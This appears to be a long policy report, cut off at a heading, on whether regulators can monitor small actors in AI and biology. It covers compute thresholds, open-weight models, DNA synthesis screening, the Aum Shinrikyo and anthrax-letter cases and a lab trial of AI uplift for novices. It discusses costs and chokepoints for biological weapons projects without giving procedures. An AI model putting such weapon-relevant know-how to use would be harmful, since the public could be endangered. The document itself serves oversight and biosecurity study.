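# Can National Regulators Monitor Small Actors in AI and Biology?

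## What does it mean to monitor small actors?

A national regulator monitors a technology by collecting information about who works with it, what they buy and what they build. In AI and biology, regulators have mostly monitored large organisations, such as companies that train the most capable AI models and institutes that keep dangerous pathogens. But work in both fields is getting cheaper, and both rely on tools that have harmless and harmful uses. This raises the question of whether even a rich government could also notice a dangerous project run by one person or a handful of people with little money.

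A regulator might have a few hundred staff and the legal power to demand records and enter premises. A small actor might be one person in the same country with a rented room, a computer, forty thousand dollars and perhaps some used laboratory equipment. This person applies for no licence, has no employer and publishes nothing. To monitor them, the regulator would have to learn that the room exists and distinguish it from the rooms of students, hobbyists and start-ups who buy much the same things, all before anyone is harmed.

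A small actor is an individual or group with a budget between thousands and a few million dollars and no state backing. Those near the top of that range can hire staff and rent serious equipment. Monitoring is the routine collection of information that lets a regulator notice a dangerous project before it does harm, so a police inquiry opened after an attack does not count. Much of the policy debate concerns chokepoints, which are scarce inputs or services that few suppliers sell, so that one check at a supplier reaches many users. A chokepoint is less effective the more easily users can find alternatives.

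### What AI work needs, and what shows

Skilled people build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is by far the easiest of these three inputs to regulate. Large training runs often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Inspectors can count chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and some steps in the manufacturing chain have only one company. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are information, which people can copy and share without using it up.

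During training, a model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. This work is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations, which grows with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number of passes over that data. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second completes about $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ in thirty days, and a thousand such chips reach the same total in about 43 minutes. Training compute therefore measures the size of a job regardless of how fast or where it runs. This makes it convenient for lawmakers, some of whom attach duties to models above a set amount, called a compute threshold.

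The best method available for monitoring large developers leaves out small ones by design. Sastry and colleagues advise regulators not to monitor small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, and they accept that some specialised models with dangerous abilities may need little compute.

The line between large and small actors also moves as algorithms improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a job that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 125 of the same chips in two years. The series ends in 2023, so the current pace could differ. The know-how behind these gains is very hard to monitor. It sits in code, documents and people's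 heads, and as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters so that anyone can run or alter the model on their own hardware. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a regulator who watches for large clusters of chips is monitoring whoever trained the model rather than the people who download it. With a hosted model, by contrast, every request passes through the provider's servers, where the provider can keep logs and cut off an account. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that users of open weights can work on a local machine or on rented hardware without sharing data with the developer. This privacy benefits a hospital with confidential records, but it also limits anyone's ability to spot misuse.

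### What biological work needs, and what shows

The inputs for biology look easier to monitor, since nearly all of them are physical objects. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) groups them into equipment, laboratory supplies and biological materials, and adds a planning stage that requires only information. Most of that information is already public, because scientists publish their methods so that others can repeat them. A regulator who wanted to track readers of the scientific literature would have to track the whole profession.

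Equipment sales do leave records, but these are weak evidence. Ordinary suppliers sell to universities and companies, other firms cater to schools and citizen scientists, and laboratories resell what they no longer need. Records of these sales reveal almost nothing about a buyer's purpose, because a school class, a brewery and a would-be attacker can all use the same machine. Regulators face this problem in both AI and biology, even when they can see an input clearly.

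Possession of pathogens is more informative, because few people have a good reason to hold the most dangerous ones. But *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) lists natural sources, theft, purchase from an insider and synthesis as possible origins, and a registry of laboratories covers only some of these.

DNA synthesis is a plausible chokepoint. A researcher who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company that builds and ships the molecule. The company then has a record of the customer's name, address, payment and requested sequence. It can compare the sequence with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and it can ask who the customer is. Whether the law requires these checks varies by country. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory,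 make this monitoring less effective because the supplier may see only the sale of the machine instead of every DNA order.

The falling cost of sequencing a human genome, which people often use to illustrate the falling cost of biology, is poor evidence for how fast the risk from small actors is growing. Patrick and Barton give $2.7 billion and thirteen years for the first genome, against $600 and less than a day now. These figures are for reading DNA, whereas writing it and doing anything dangerous with the result are different tasks with their own costs.

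### Three tests of effective monitoring

A government can collect a lot of information and still miss what it cares about. Whether monitoring works depends on its coverage, accuracy and timeliness.

Coverage is the share of projects that a regulator can see at all. Coverage of dangerous projects matters most, and it may well be lower than overall coverage, because people with something to hide have a reason to stay out of view. A registry that lists 95% of a country's laboratories could list a much smaller share of the dangerous ones.

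Accuracy is how well a regulator judges the projects it examines. A miss is a dangerous project that the regulator examines and wrongly clears. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless projects that a check wrongly flags. Making a check stricter usually reduces misses but raises the false alarm rate, and making it more lenient usually does the opposite.

Monitoring is timely if regulators learn of a danger before it causes harm. In AI, the deadline can come early because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied its weights. In biology, the deadline may come at purchase, production or release, and a regulator who finds out at release can at best start responding sooner.

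These multiply. If $c$ is coverage of dangerous projects, $m$ the miss rate among those in view, and $t$ the share of correct detections that arrive in time, then the chance of stopping a given dangerous project through monitoring is

$$P = c \times (1 - m) \times t$$

With 80% coverage, a 10% miss rate and 70% of detections in time, $P$ is about 50%. These numbers are invented and quite generous. If coverage falls to 20% and the rest stays the same, $P$ drops to about 13%, however good the analysts are. The formula doesn't include false alarms, but they determine how burdensome monitoring is, since each one takes staff time and intrudes on somebody who did nothing wrong.

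### Why nuclear material is easier

Nuclear inspectors have used similar tests, with numerical thresholds, for decades. The 2022 edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates that turning material into weapon components would take seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Planners use such estimates to decide how often inspectors need to visit and what probability of detection to aim for. Inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*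 (2026).

Nuclear inspectors have a small number of places to visit. In 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations worldwide, or about two per location, according to a summary of its annual report by the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*.

Almost none of this carries over neatly to pathogens or AI models. Neither a pathogen nor a model's weights has a significant quantity, because a pathogen reproduces and copying weights costs nothing. The 25 kg threshold for uranium-235 also stays fixed, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. Sastry and colleagues, who otherwise find the comparison between chips and uranium encouraging, add that chips give off no radiation for a border guard to detect. They also point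 out that a published bomb design is of little use without the material, whereas published weights let a person with moderate skills skip the expensive training. However, they count between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, so the chip industry is more concentrated than the industries making those goods. This supports monitoring large AI developers, but does little to help regulators monitor a small actor in a rented room.

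Sastry and colleagues also observe that no act of nuclear terrorism has occurred in nearly 80 years, and they partly credit the inspection system. That seems fair, but the difficulty of making the material probably helped a good deal too, and the historical record cannot show how much each contributed.

Even nuclear inspectors struggle to rule out undeclared material and activities. Elbalad News reports that, of the 138 states that had accepted both full safeguards and the IAEA's additional inspection powers, the agency concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 63, it could vouch only for declared material because its checks for undeclared material and activities were still under way. Worrying small actors in AI and biology declare nothing, so monitoring them starts with finding undeclared activity, the harder part of nuclear monitoring.

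Monitoring also weakens when inspectors lose access. The International Atomic Energy Agency had put Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kg. Since the war of June 2025, its inspectors have been unable to visit the affected sites. The Associated Press reports that by June 2026 the agency could provide no information on the stockpile's current size or location.

### Who does the watching

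"The regulator" is a convenient shorthand for several institutions that see quite different things.

A licensing regulator requires people to register before they may do something. In the United States, for example, the Federal Select Agent Program requires everyone who possesses, uses or transfers any of the pathogens and toxins on its list to register, regardless of who funds the work. A malicious person will not register, but the requirement still has some use because it makes unregistered possession itself illegal. The authorities still have to find that person, but they can then step in without proving that anyone planned an attack.

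Funding agencies have a softer form of control, in that they attach safety conditions to grants and can withdraw the money. Batalis found in December 2024 that all the other major US oversight mechanisms she surveyed for biological research applied only to federally funded work. Some of those rules have since changed, but grant conditions cannot bind someone who pays for the work with their own savings.

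Private suppliers have the most direct contact with small actors, since even a very small project usually has to buy something. Batalis divides customer screening, also called know-your-customer, into checking whether buyers are who they claim to be, whether they have suitable credentials, and whether they have a valid need. All three are hard to establish. A new start-up or a small foreign institute may look suspicious because the supplier has never heard of it, and researchers often change employers. Each supplier also sees only its own sales, so some experts have proposed a shared verification system that could detect a pattern across several purchases. In AI, the comparable suppliers are the companies that rent out computing power and those that host models.

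Police and intelligence services monitor people rather than inputs. They can act on a tip from a relative, an online threat or a known association with an extremist group, even if the suspect has bought nothing unusual. In 2018 German authorities in Cologne foiled a plot by a jihadist group that, according to Patrick and Barton, had already produced the toxin ricin. This was a narrow success on timeliness. It is much weaker evidence of coverage, because nobody can count the plots that police did not hear about.

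A person working in a rented room has no licence or grant, so a regulator can learn about the project only from suppliers or the police. If the project consists of running an open-weight model on a computer the person already owns, the police are the only remaining source.

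## What can a small actor do with AI?

A small actor who wants a capable AI model can train one, download a published one, or pay to use one on a company's servers. Training costs by far the most, and much of the research on how AI spreads to people with little money starts there.

### Falling costs help rich and poor alike

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break the cost of training into two conversions. Money buys computing operations at a rate that depends on hardware, and those operations produce performance at a rate that depends on algorithms. An investment $i$ therefore gives performance

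$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $f_h$ stands for the hardware and $f_a$ for the algorithms. Both keep improving. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of test pictures. By 2021 it cost $5, which works out at a nearly fourfold fall every year.

As AI training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, and this performance effect benefits the richest developers too. They imagine a large company, a smaller firm and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with a certain capability. As efficiency improves, the company gets there first, then the firm, and eventually the individual, but by then the company is training models that the individual cannot afford.

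On this argument, small actors gain a lot but catch up only where extra performance stops being worth much. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so no developer can now get far ahead at that task. There can also be a practical ceiling. A voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a few fixed commands gains nothing from recognising rare words better. Steeply diminishing returns would have much the same effect.

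The gap between leading developers and small actors can also widen. The simple version of the argument assumes that everyone's budget stays constant, but AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the leading companies. These companies have also become more reluctant to publish their algorithms. In direct contests such as financial trading, even a slight edge can bring most of the reward.

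If an ability becomes dangerous at some fixed level of performance, anyone who reaches that level is a concern for regulators, however far ahead the leading developers have moved. The lead still matters for defence, since the leaders can use their better models to protect others. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to poorer groups a "critical period", and they expect it to be short.

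### From 100 million dollars to one million

How short depends on how fast costs fall. Take a model that costs 100 million dollars to train, which is about the top of the reported range for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. A small actor near the top of the budget range could afford one million. If the cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}$$

This gives about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold and 1.7 years at sixteenfold.

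The threefold figure comes from the 2012–2023 data behind the eight-month halving time. More recent estimates are higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, its author drew a line through the models that reached it with the least compute. The compute needed fell sixteenfold a year on the median line, and about sixtyfold on an average that used the author's own weights. The author expected a fall of about twentyfold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

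Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical method to put many different tests on one scale. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones, though they consider the two broadly consistent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, published a newsletter post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with a best guess for algorithmic progress of about tenfold a year and an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

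| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years from 100 million to 1 million dollars | Years from 100 million to 40,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the ranges from Epoch AI and MIRI | 6.6 | 11.3 |
| 3-fold | Language models, 2012–2023 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| 6-fold | Middle value, for illustration | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 10-fold | Best guess from Epoch AI | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 16-fold | Median from MIRI | 1.7 | 2.8 |
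| 60-fold | Weighted average from MIRI | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The published rates cover only the amount of compute needed, and hardware is also getting cheaper. If the price performance of chips doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for 2006 to 2021, a threefold annual fall in compute becomes a 4.2-fold annual fall in its cost. But compute is only part of the total cost. A large training run is difficult to engineer, so a small actor would also have to pay for skilled people and failed attempts.

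These rates are all uncertain. The estimates Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers often keep their training compute secret and tests go out of date quickly, so some of the trend lines are based on only a handful of models. A few imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

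Small actors also gain less from some improvements, which help most at large scale. The same post describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 on training runs of $10^{15}$ operations and by a factor of 26 on runs of $3 \times 10^{16}$. If much of the measured progress is like this, people with small budgets get less of it than the headline rates suggest. However, these experiments were tiny by current standards, and the researchers extrapolated from them across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also reports that the largest advances historically took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Small actors therefore probably won't discover such advances, though they can copy them once somebody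 publishes them.

Two to four years seems a reasonable central guess for how long the cost will take to fall to one million dollars, but there is a substantial chance that it will take less or more time than that.

### Using a model that somebody else paid for

A small actor can skip this wait by downloading an open-weight model once a developer publishes one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheaper open-weight models have matched expensive closed ones after a short delay, "often less than a year". Every wait in the table is longer than that. For most small actors, what large developers choose to publish therefore probably matters more than the cost of training. The delay could lengthen if those developers stop publishing their best models. Fogelson and colleagues call the evidence on whether the gap is growing or shrinking sparse and ambivalent.

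People can also adapt a published model to a new purpose, which costs far less than training one. The original developer starts with random numbers and has to train the model on an enormous amount of text. Someone adapting the model starts with the finished weights and continues the training on a much smaller set of examples. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the developer used ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the adapter uses ten million. At the same cost per token, a job that cost the developer 100 million dollars would cost the adapter 100 dollars. The adapter will need several attempts, but even a hundredfold overrun would cost only 10,000 dollars.

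Another method is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. Distillation only works if someone has already trained the larger model.

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which people can increasingly run on consumer hardware. He first collected test scores for more than 5,000 language models published on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The number of parameters needed to average 35% across six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. A score of 35% was respectable, since the best model of any size scored only 52%.

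Puri took past cases of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, and split each one into tasks such as writing a post or generating a few seconds of speech. He measured the computing power that small models need for each task and added up the totals, varying uncertain details such as image size. Most of the campaigns could have run on a single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop computer. Ten of the older chips, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would have been enough for even the highest estimates. Each of the ordinary research and business workloads he measured, such as predicting protein structures, took more computing power than any of the campaigns.

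This shows that a small actor can afford to produce the material for such a campaign, but not that the campaign would work. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proven that models of this size are good enough, and that high test scores can mislead. He does cite experiments with people. In one, models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, participants recognised faked faces only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Puri consulted many of his sources in May 2025, and if the trend he found has continued, today's small models are considerably better.

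Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to fraud and disinformation, but it could still limit work that only the strongest systems can do.

### The cost of running a model

The strongest argument for a lasting barrier to small actors is that a model still costs money to use once it is trained. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) note in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the largest models need several graphics processors just to run. Developers also get better results by letting a model work longer on each problem or make many attempts at it, so the bill for a hard task can rise even while the price of each token falls.

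Repeated attempts show how quickly this gets expensive. Fogelson and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chance $s$ that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds follows

$$\ln s = a k^b$$

with $a$ and $b$ both negative. If $a$ is −1.6 and $b$ is −0.3 (invented values), a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, ten attempts 45%, a hundred 67% and a thousand 82%. A user who wants 82% instead of 20% pays a thousand times as much. The user also needs some way to tell which attempt worked. With computer code this can be as simple as running it, but where the only test is a physical experiment, a thousand candidate answers may be of little use.

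Pilz and colleagues also point out that a company that can afford a lot of computing power can run many copies of a model at once, which a person with one machine cannot do.

The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen very fast. Puri puts the price of GPT-4 in early 2023 at $120 per million output tokens, and the price of GPT-4.1, a later model with comparable scores on many tests, at about one-fifteenth of that. A budget of $40,000 bought about 330 million output tokens from GPT-4 in early 2023 and buys about five billion from GPT-4.1.

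Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they had. Under the scaling rules they use, a tenfold fall in running costs lets a user run a model ten times larger, which takes a hundred times as much compute to train. In their calculations, people who spend a fixed budget on running models therefore catch up much faster than people who spend it on training them.

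They also checked this against commercial prices and found that, among models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, the best had come close to the best model at any price on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The data are sparse and end in May 2025, and exam questions are short, so this is weak evidence about projects that require an AI system to run for days. Running costs seem to be a real barrier for the newest and longest tasks, but a weak one for tasks the best systems could already do a couple of years earlier.

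### Will small budgets catch up in the end?

Gundlach and colleagues also argue, more boldly, that models trained on a small fixed budget ("meek" models) will nearly match the best models even if the leaders keep raising their spending exponentially.

The argument rests on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as training compute $C$ grows, but ever more slowly:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

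In their example, a meek developer and a leading developer both start with a budget of 1,000 dollars. Each year, better hardware makes a dollar go 1.4 times as far and better algorithms make it go 2.8 times as far, for both developers. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten. By then the leader is spending more than 300 million dollars on a training run, while the meek developer is still spending 1,000.

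The timing depends on the assumptions, and with an older scaling rule the gap peaks only after about ten years. The real-world evidence on training is inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues had to use model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, and on that measure the gap looked constant or even growing. They add that a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in skill. For example, few words in a large body of text depend on arithmetic, so a model that has learned to add may have only a slightly lower loss than one that hasn't. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models trained by trial and error or on artificial data instead of human text, which is how developers now get some of their gains.

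Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three original researchers, have since narrowed the claim. They prove that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). Otherwise, it persists or widens.

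As two models improve, the gap between their success rates on a short task can shrink while the gap between the longest tasks they can finish grows. Suppose a leading model makes an error on 0.1% of the steps in a task and a meek model on 1%, and that a single error ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the leading model succeeds 99% of the time and the meek model 90%. The longest task that each can finish half the time is about 690 steps for the leading model and 69 for the meek model. If both error rates fall tenfold, the gap on the ten-step task shrinks from nine percentage points to one, while the gap in task length grows from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

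Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some harms depend mainly on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to automate an email scam or guide a novice through key steps of a weapons project. A small actor will eventually have a model that crosses it. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, and the existence of stronger programs doesn't change that result. Actors with large budgets should keep an advantage where there is no obvious limit, such as in the number of targets an attacker can reach and how quickly the attacker adapts to a defence.

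Running costs tend to limit small actors more on long projects than on tasks of fixed difficulty. A task of fixed difficulty gets cheaper every year, so a small actor can wait until it is affordable. Long projects are harder to buy because spending more to run a model helps only up to a point. Fogelson and colleagues cite signs of sharply diminishing returns on tests by METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. A small actor with a weaker model therefore can't expect it to finish what the best systems can just by paying to run it longer.

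None of this shows how soon small actors will cross any particular threshold. The gap can widen for years before it closes. Fogelson and colleagues expect some abilities to spread widely while others stay with a few wealthy developers.

### Small models for biology

Some specialised models were cheap to train from the start. Scientists use biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, to predict the shape of proteins or design new ones. RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source program that predicts protein structures, has 130 million parameters, and its developers trained it for four weeks on eight chips. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) calculated that this training would have cost about $10,000 at the cloud prices of September 2023.

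The job took at most $3.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A single chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would finish it in just over four days. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for biological models, about 270 times higher. AlphaFold, a better-known program for the same purpose, took about $10^{20}$ operations, according to Pilz and colleagues, or roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for the GPT-3 language model.

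Estimates of falling costs matter much less for biological AI models, because a person with 40,000 dollars could have paid for a training run like RoseTTAFold's in 2023. Few would need to, since researchers routinely publish these tools for others to use. The developers are mostly university groups and small companies in many countries, working on vaccines and drugs. Moulange and colleagues conclude that limits on compute are unlikely to work for most such models, and that it is hard to say in advance which are dangerous.

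Being able to afford to train a biological AI model is not enough to make a biological weapon. Developers need specialised biological data, which can be scarcer than chips. A predicted structure or a new protein design is only information, and making it physically takes materials and laboratory skill. Moulange and colleagues knew of no public case in which anyone had tried to use such a tool to cause harm. They expected misuse to come first from well-funded, technically competent groups such as state weapons programmes, and only later, as the tools become easier to use, from people with less skill.

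## What can a small actor do in biology?

Few groups outside governments are known to have tried to make biological weapons, and the richest of them failed. Some much smaller teams have done difficult work with viruses, but their members were trained scientists. How far a small actor could get therefore depends largely on how much of that training AI systems and hired services can replace.

### Aum Shinrikyo

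Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world and tried to hasten it. By the mid-1990s it had around 10,000 followers in Japan, more in Russia, and hundreds of millions of dollars. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive known outside a government. Seiichi Endo, a former virology graduate student at Kyoto University, ran the programme in the group's own laboratories.

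The group attempted about ten biological attacks in the first half of the 1990s, and none is known to have hurt anyone. Members released anthrax bacteria from an office building and from trucks near the Imperial Palace in Tokyo, but they didn't know that their strain was harmless, according to the security news site OODA Loop. Bleek notes that they kept trying despite repeated failures. They also turned to chemical weapons, killing seven people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

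Much of what outsiders know about the cult's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews with former members. Some of them were on death row, according to the NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

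That explanation is plausible, but one case can't establish it. Aum used a harmless strain because it lacked knowledge rather than manual skill, and a better-informed group might have avoided the mistake. Aum had perhaps a hundred times the budget of the richest small actor, so its failure does show that money, staff and buildings are not enough.

The Japanese authorities had several chances to notice the group. In 1989 a lawyer who represented members' families disappeared with his wife and baby son. The police failed to investigate properly, although one of the group's badges was in the family's flat. In the summer of 1993, neighbours of the group's Tokyo building complained about a foul smell. Members refused to let officials inspect inside, so the officials took a sample from outside. Scientists identified anthrax bacteria in it only years later. After the Matsumoto attack, the police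 suspected a local man who had reported it. The gas had severely injured his wife.

In November 1994, police chemists found sarin residue in soil near the group's compound, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported this on 1 January 1995. The police planned a large raid for 22 March. The group's leaders expected a raid and attacked the underground on 20 March.

The police eventually suspected Aum, but too late. They had been wary of investigating the group because it had gained legal status as a religious organisation in 1989. Yet Aum was very visible for a secret weapons programme, with large buildings, thousands of members and neighbours who complained, and a person in a rented room would leave far fewer clues.

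### Small teams that succeeded

Bleek counts only one other known non-state attempt to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, the anthrax letters sent to US media offices and members of Congress in 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

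If the FBI was right, Ivins succeeded alone where Aum had failed. But he was an expert with decades of experience, an equipped laboratory and permission to work with the bacteria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, treats insiders as a separate risk because they can bypass checks on identity and authorisation. A registry of laboratories would have listed Ivins' workplace but would not have revealed his intentions.

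Small, skilled teams of scientists have also openly synthesised viruses. In 2002 three researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. The project took about three years and used roughly $300,000 of US defence funding. In 2018 a Canadian-led team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. That work cost about $100,000 and took about six months, although the horsepox genome is nearly thirty times longer than that of poliovirus. A World Health Organization committee noted that the work had not required exceptional skill, money or time.

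A small actor could afford those costs, but they exclude most of what made the projects possible. The horsepox figure leaves out salaries, the building and equipment, and the team's senior scientist had studied this family of viruses for decades. Skills that a committee of virologists considers unexceptional may still be far beyond a beginner. Both teams also bought DNA from commercial suppliers, who could in principle have checked a stranger placing the same order. Making a weapon would also require producing the virus in quantity and spreading it, which neither team had to do.

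The two syntheses suggest that cost is a weak barrier for a trained team. They provide little evidence about what someone without training could do, which is what AI companies and biosecurity researchers have worried about most.

### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a model that answers such questions well may still be unable to guide an inexperienced person through an experiment.

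*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public test of whether large language models (LLMs) help novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly chose 77 to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

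Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials. Participants received safety training and a list of supplies but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The people judging their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant.

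So few participants succeeded that the main result is hard to interpret. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, and Hong and colleagues had chosen the number of participants based on similarly optimistic assumptions. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

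Hong and colleagues therefore added an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have reduced the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it, but a tenfold increase looks very unlikely for these models and users.

Even a modest gain per task could matter over a whole project, because the chances multiply. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks, and so a 6.4% chance of completing them all. If AI raises each chance to 56%, the total rises to 17.6%, which is 2.7 times as high. But the trial showed no such large cumulative gain. Hong and colleagues estimated an improvement of 1.3 times for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

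AI did help participants get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. Yet both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

The trial was easier than a real project in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in that they could ask nobody for help and had only 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work, whereas a determined person could spend much longer.

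### When the advice was wrong

The transcripts of the participants' conversations with the AI models suggest that the trial's results are only partly explained by participants having good advice but lacking the manual skill to follow it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis of these transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The analysis focused on a task that had one of the lowest success rates and began with a planning decision participants could make entirely on a computer. Sixty of the 77 AI users requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, because the correct items were somewhere in their requests. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked.

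Twelve participants in the AI group succeeded at the task, which is 16% of the group but 41% of those with a workable plan. If the other 31 people who requested materials had also had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes. That estimate is probably too high, since people who recognised good advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the models could have caused a large part of the failure, and developers can correct a model's mistakes much faster than they can teach people laboratory skills.

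Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find a larger effect. That prediction is reasonable, but they tested only the newer models' advice. Nobody has yet published a comparable trial in which novices use those models in a laboratory.

### How developers rate newer models

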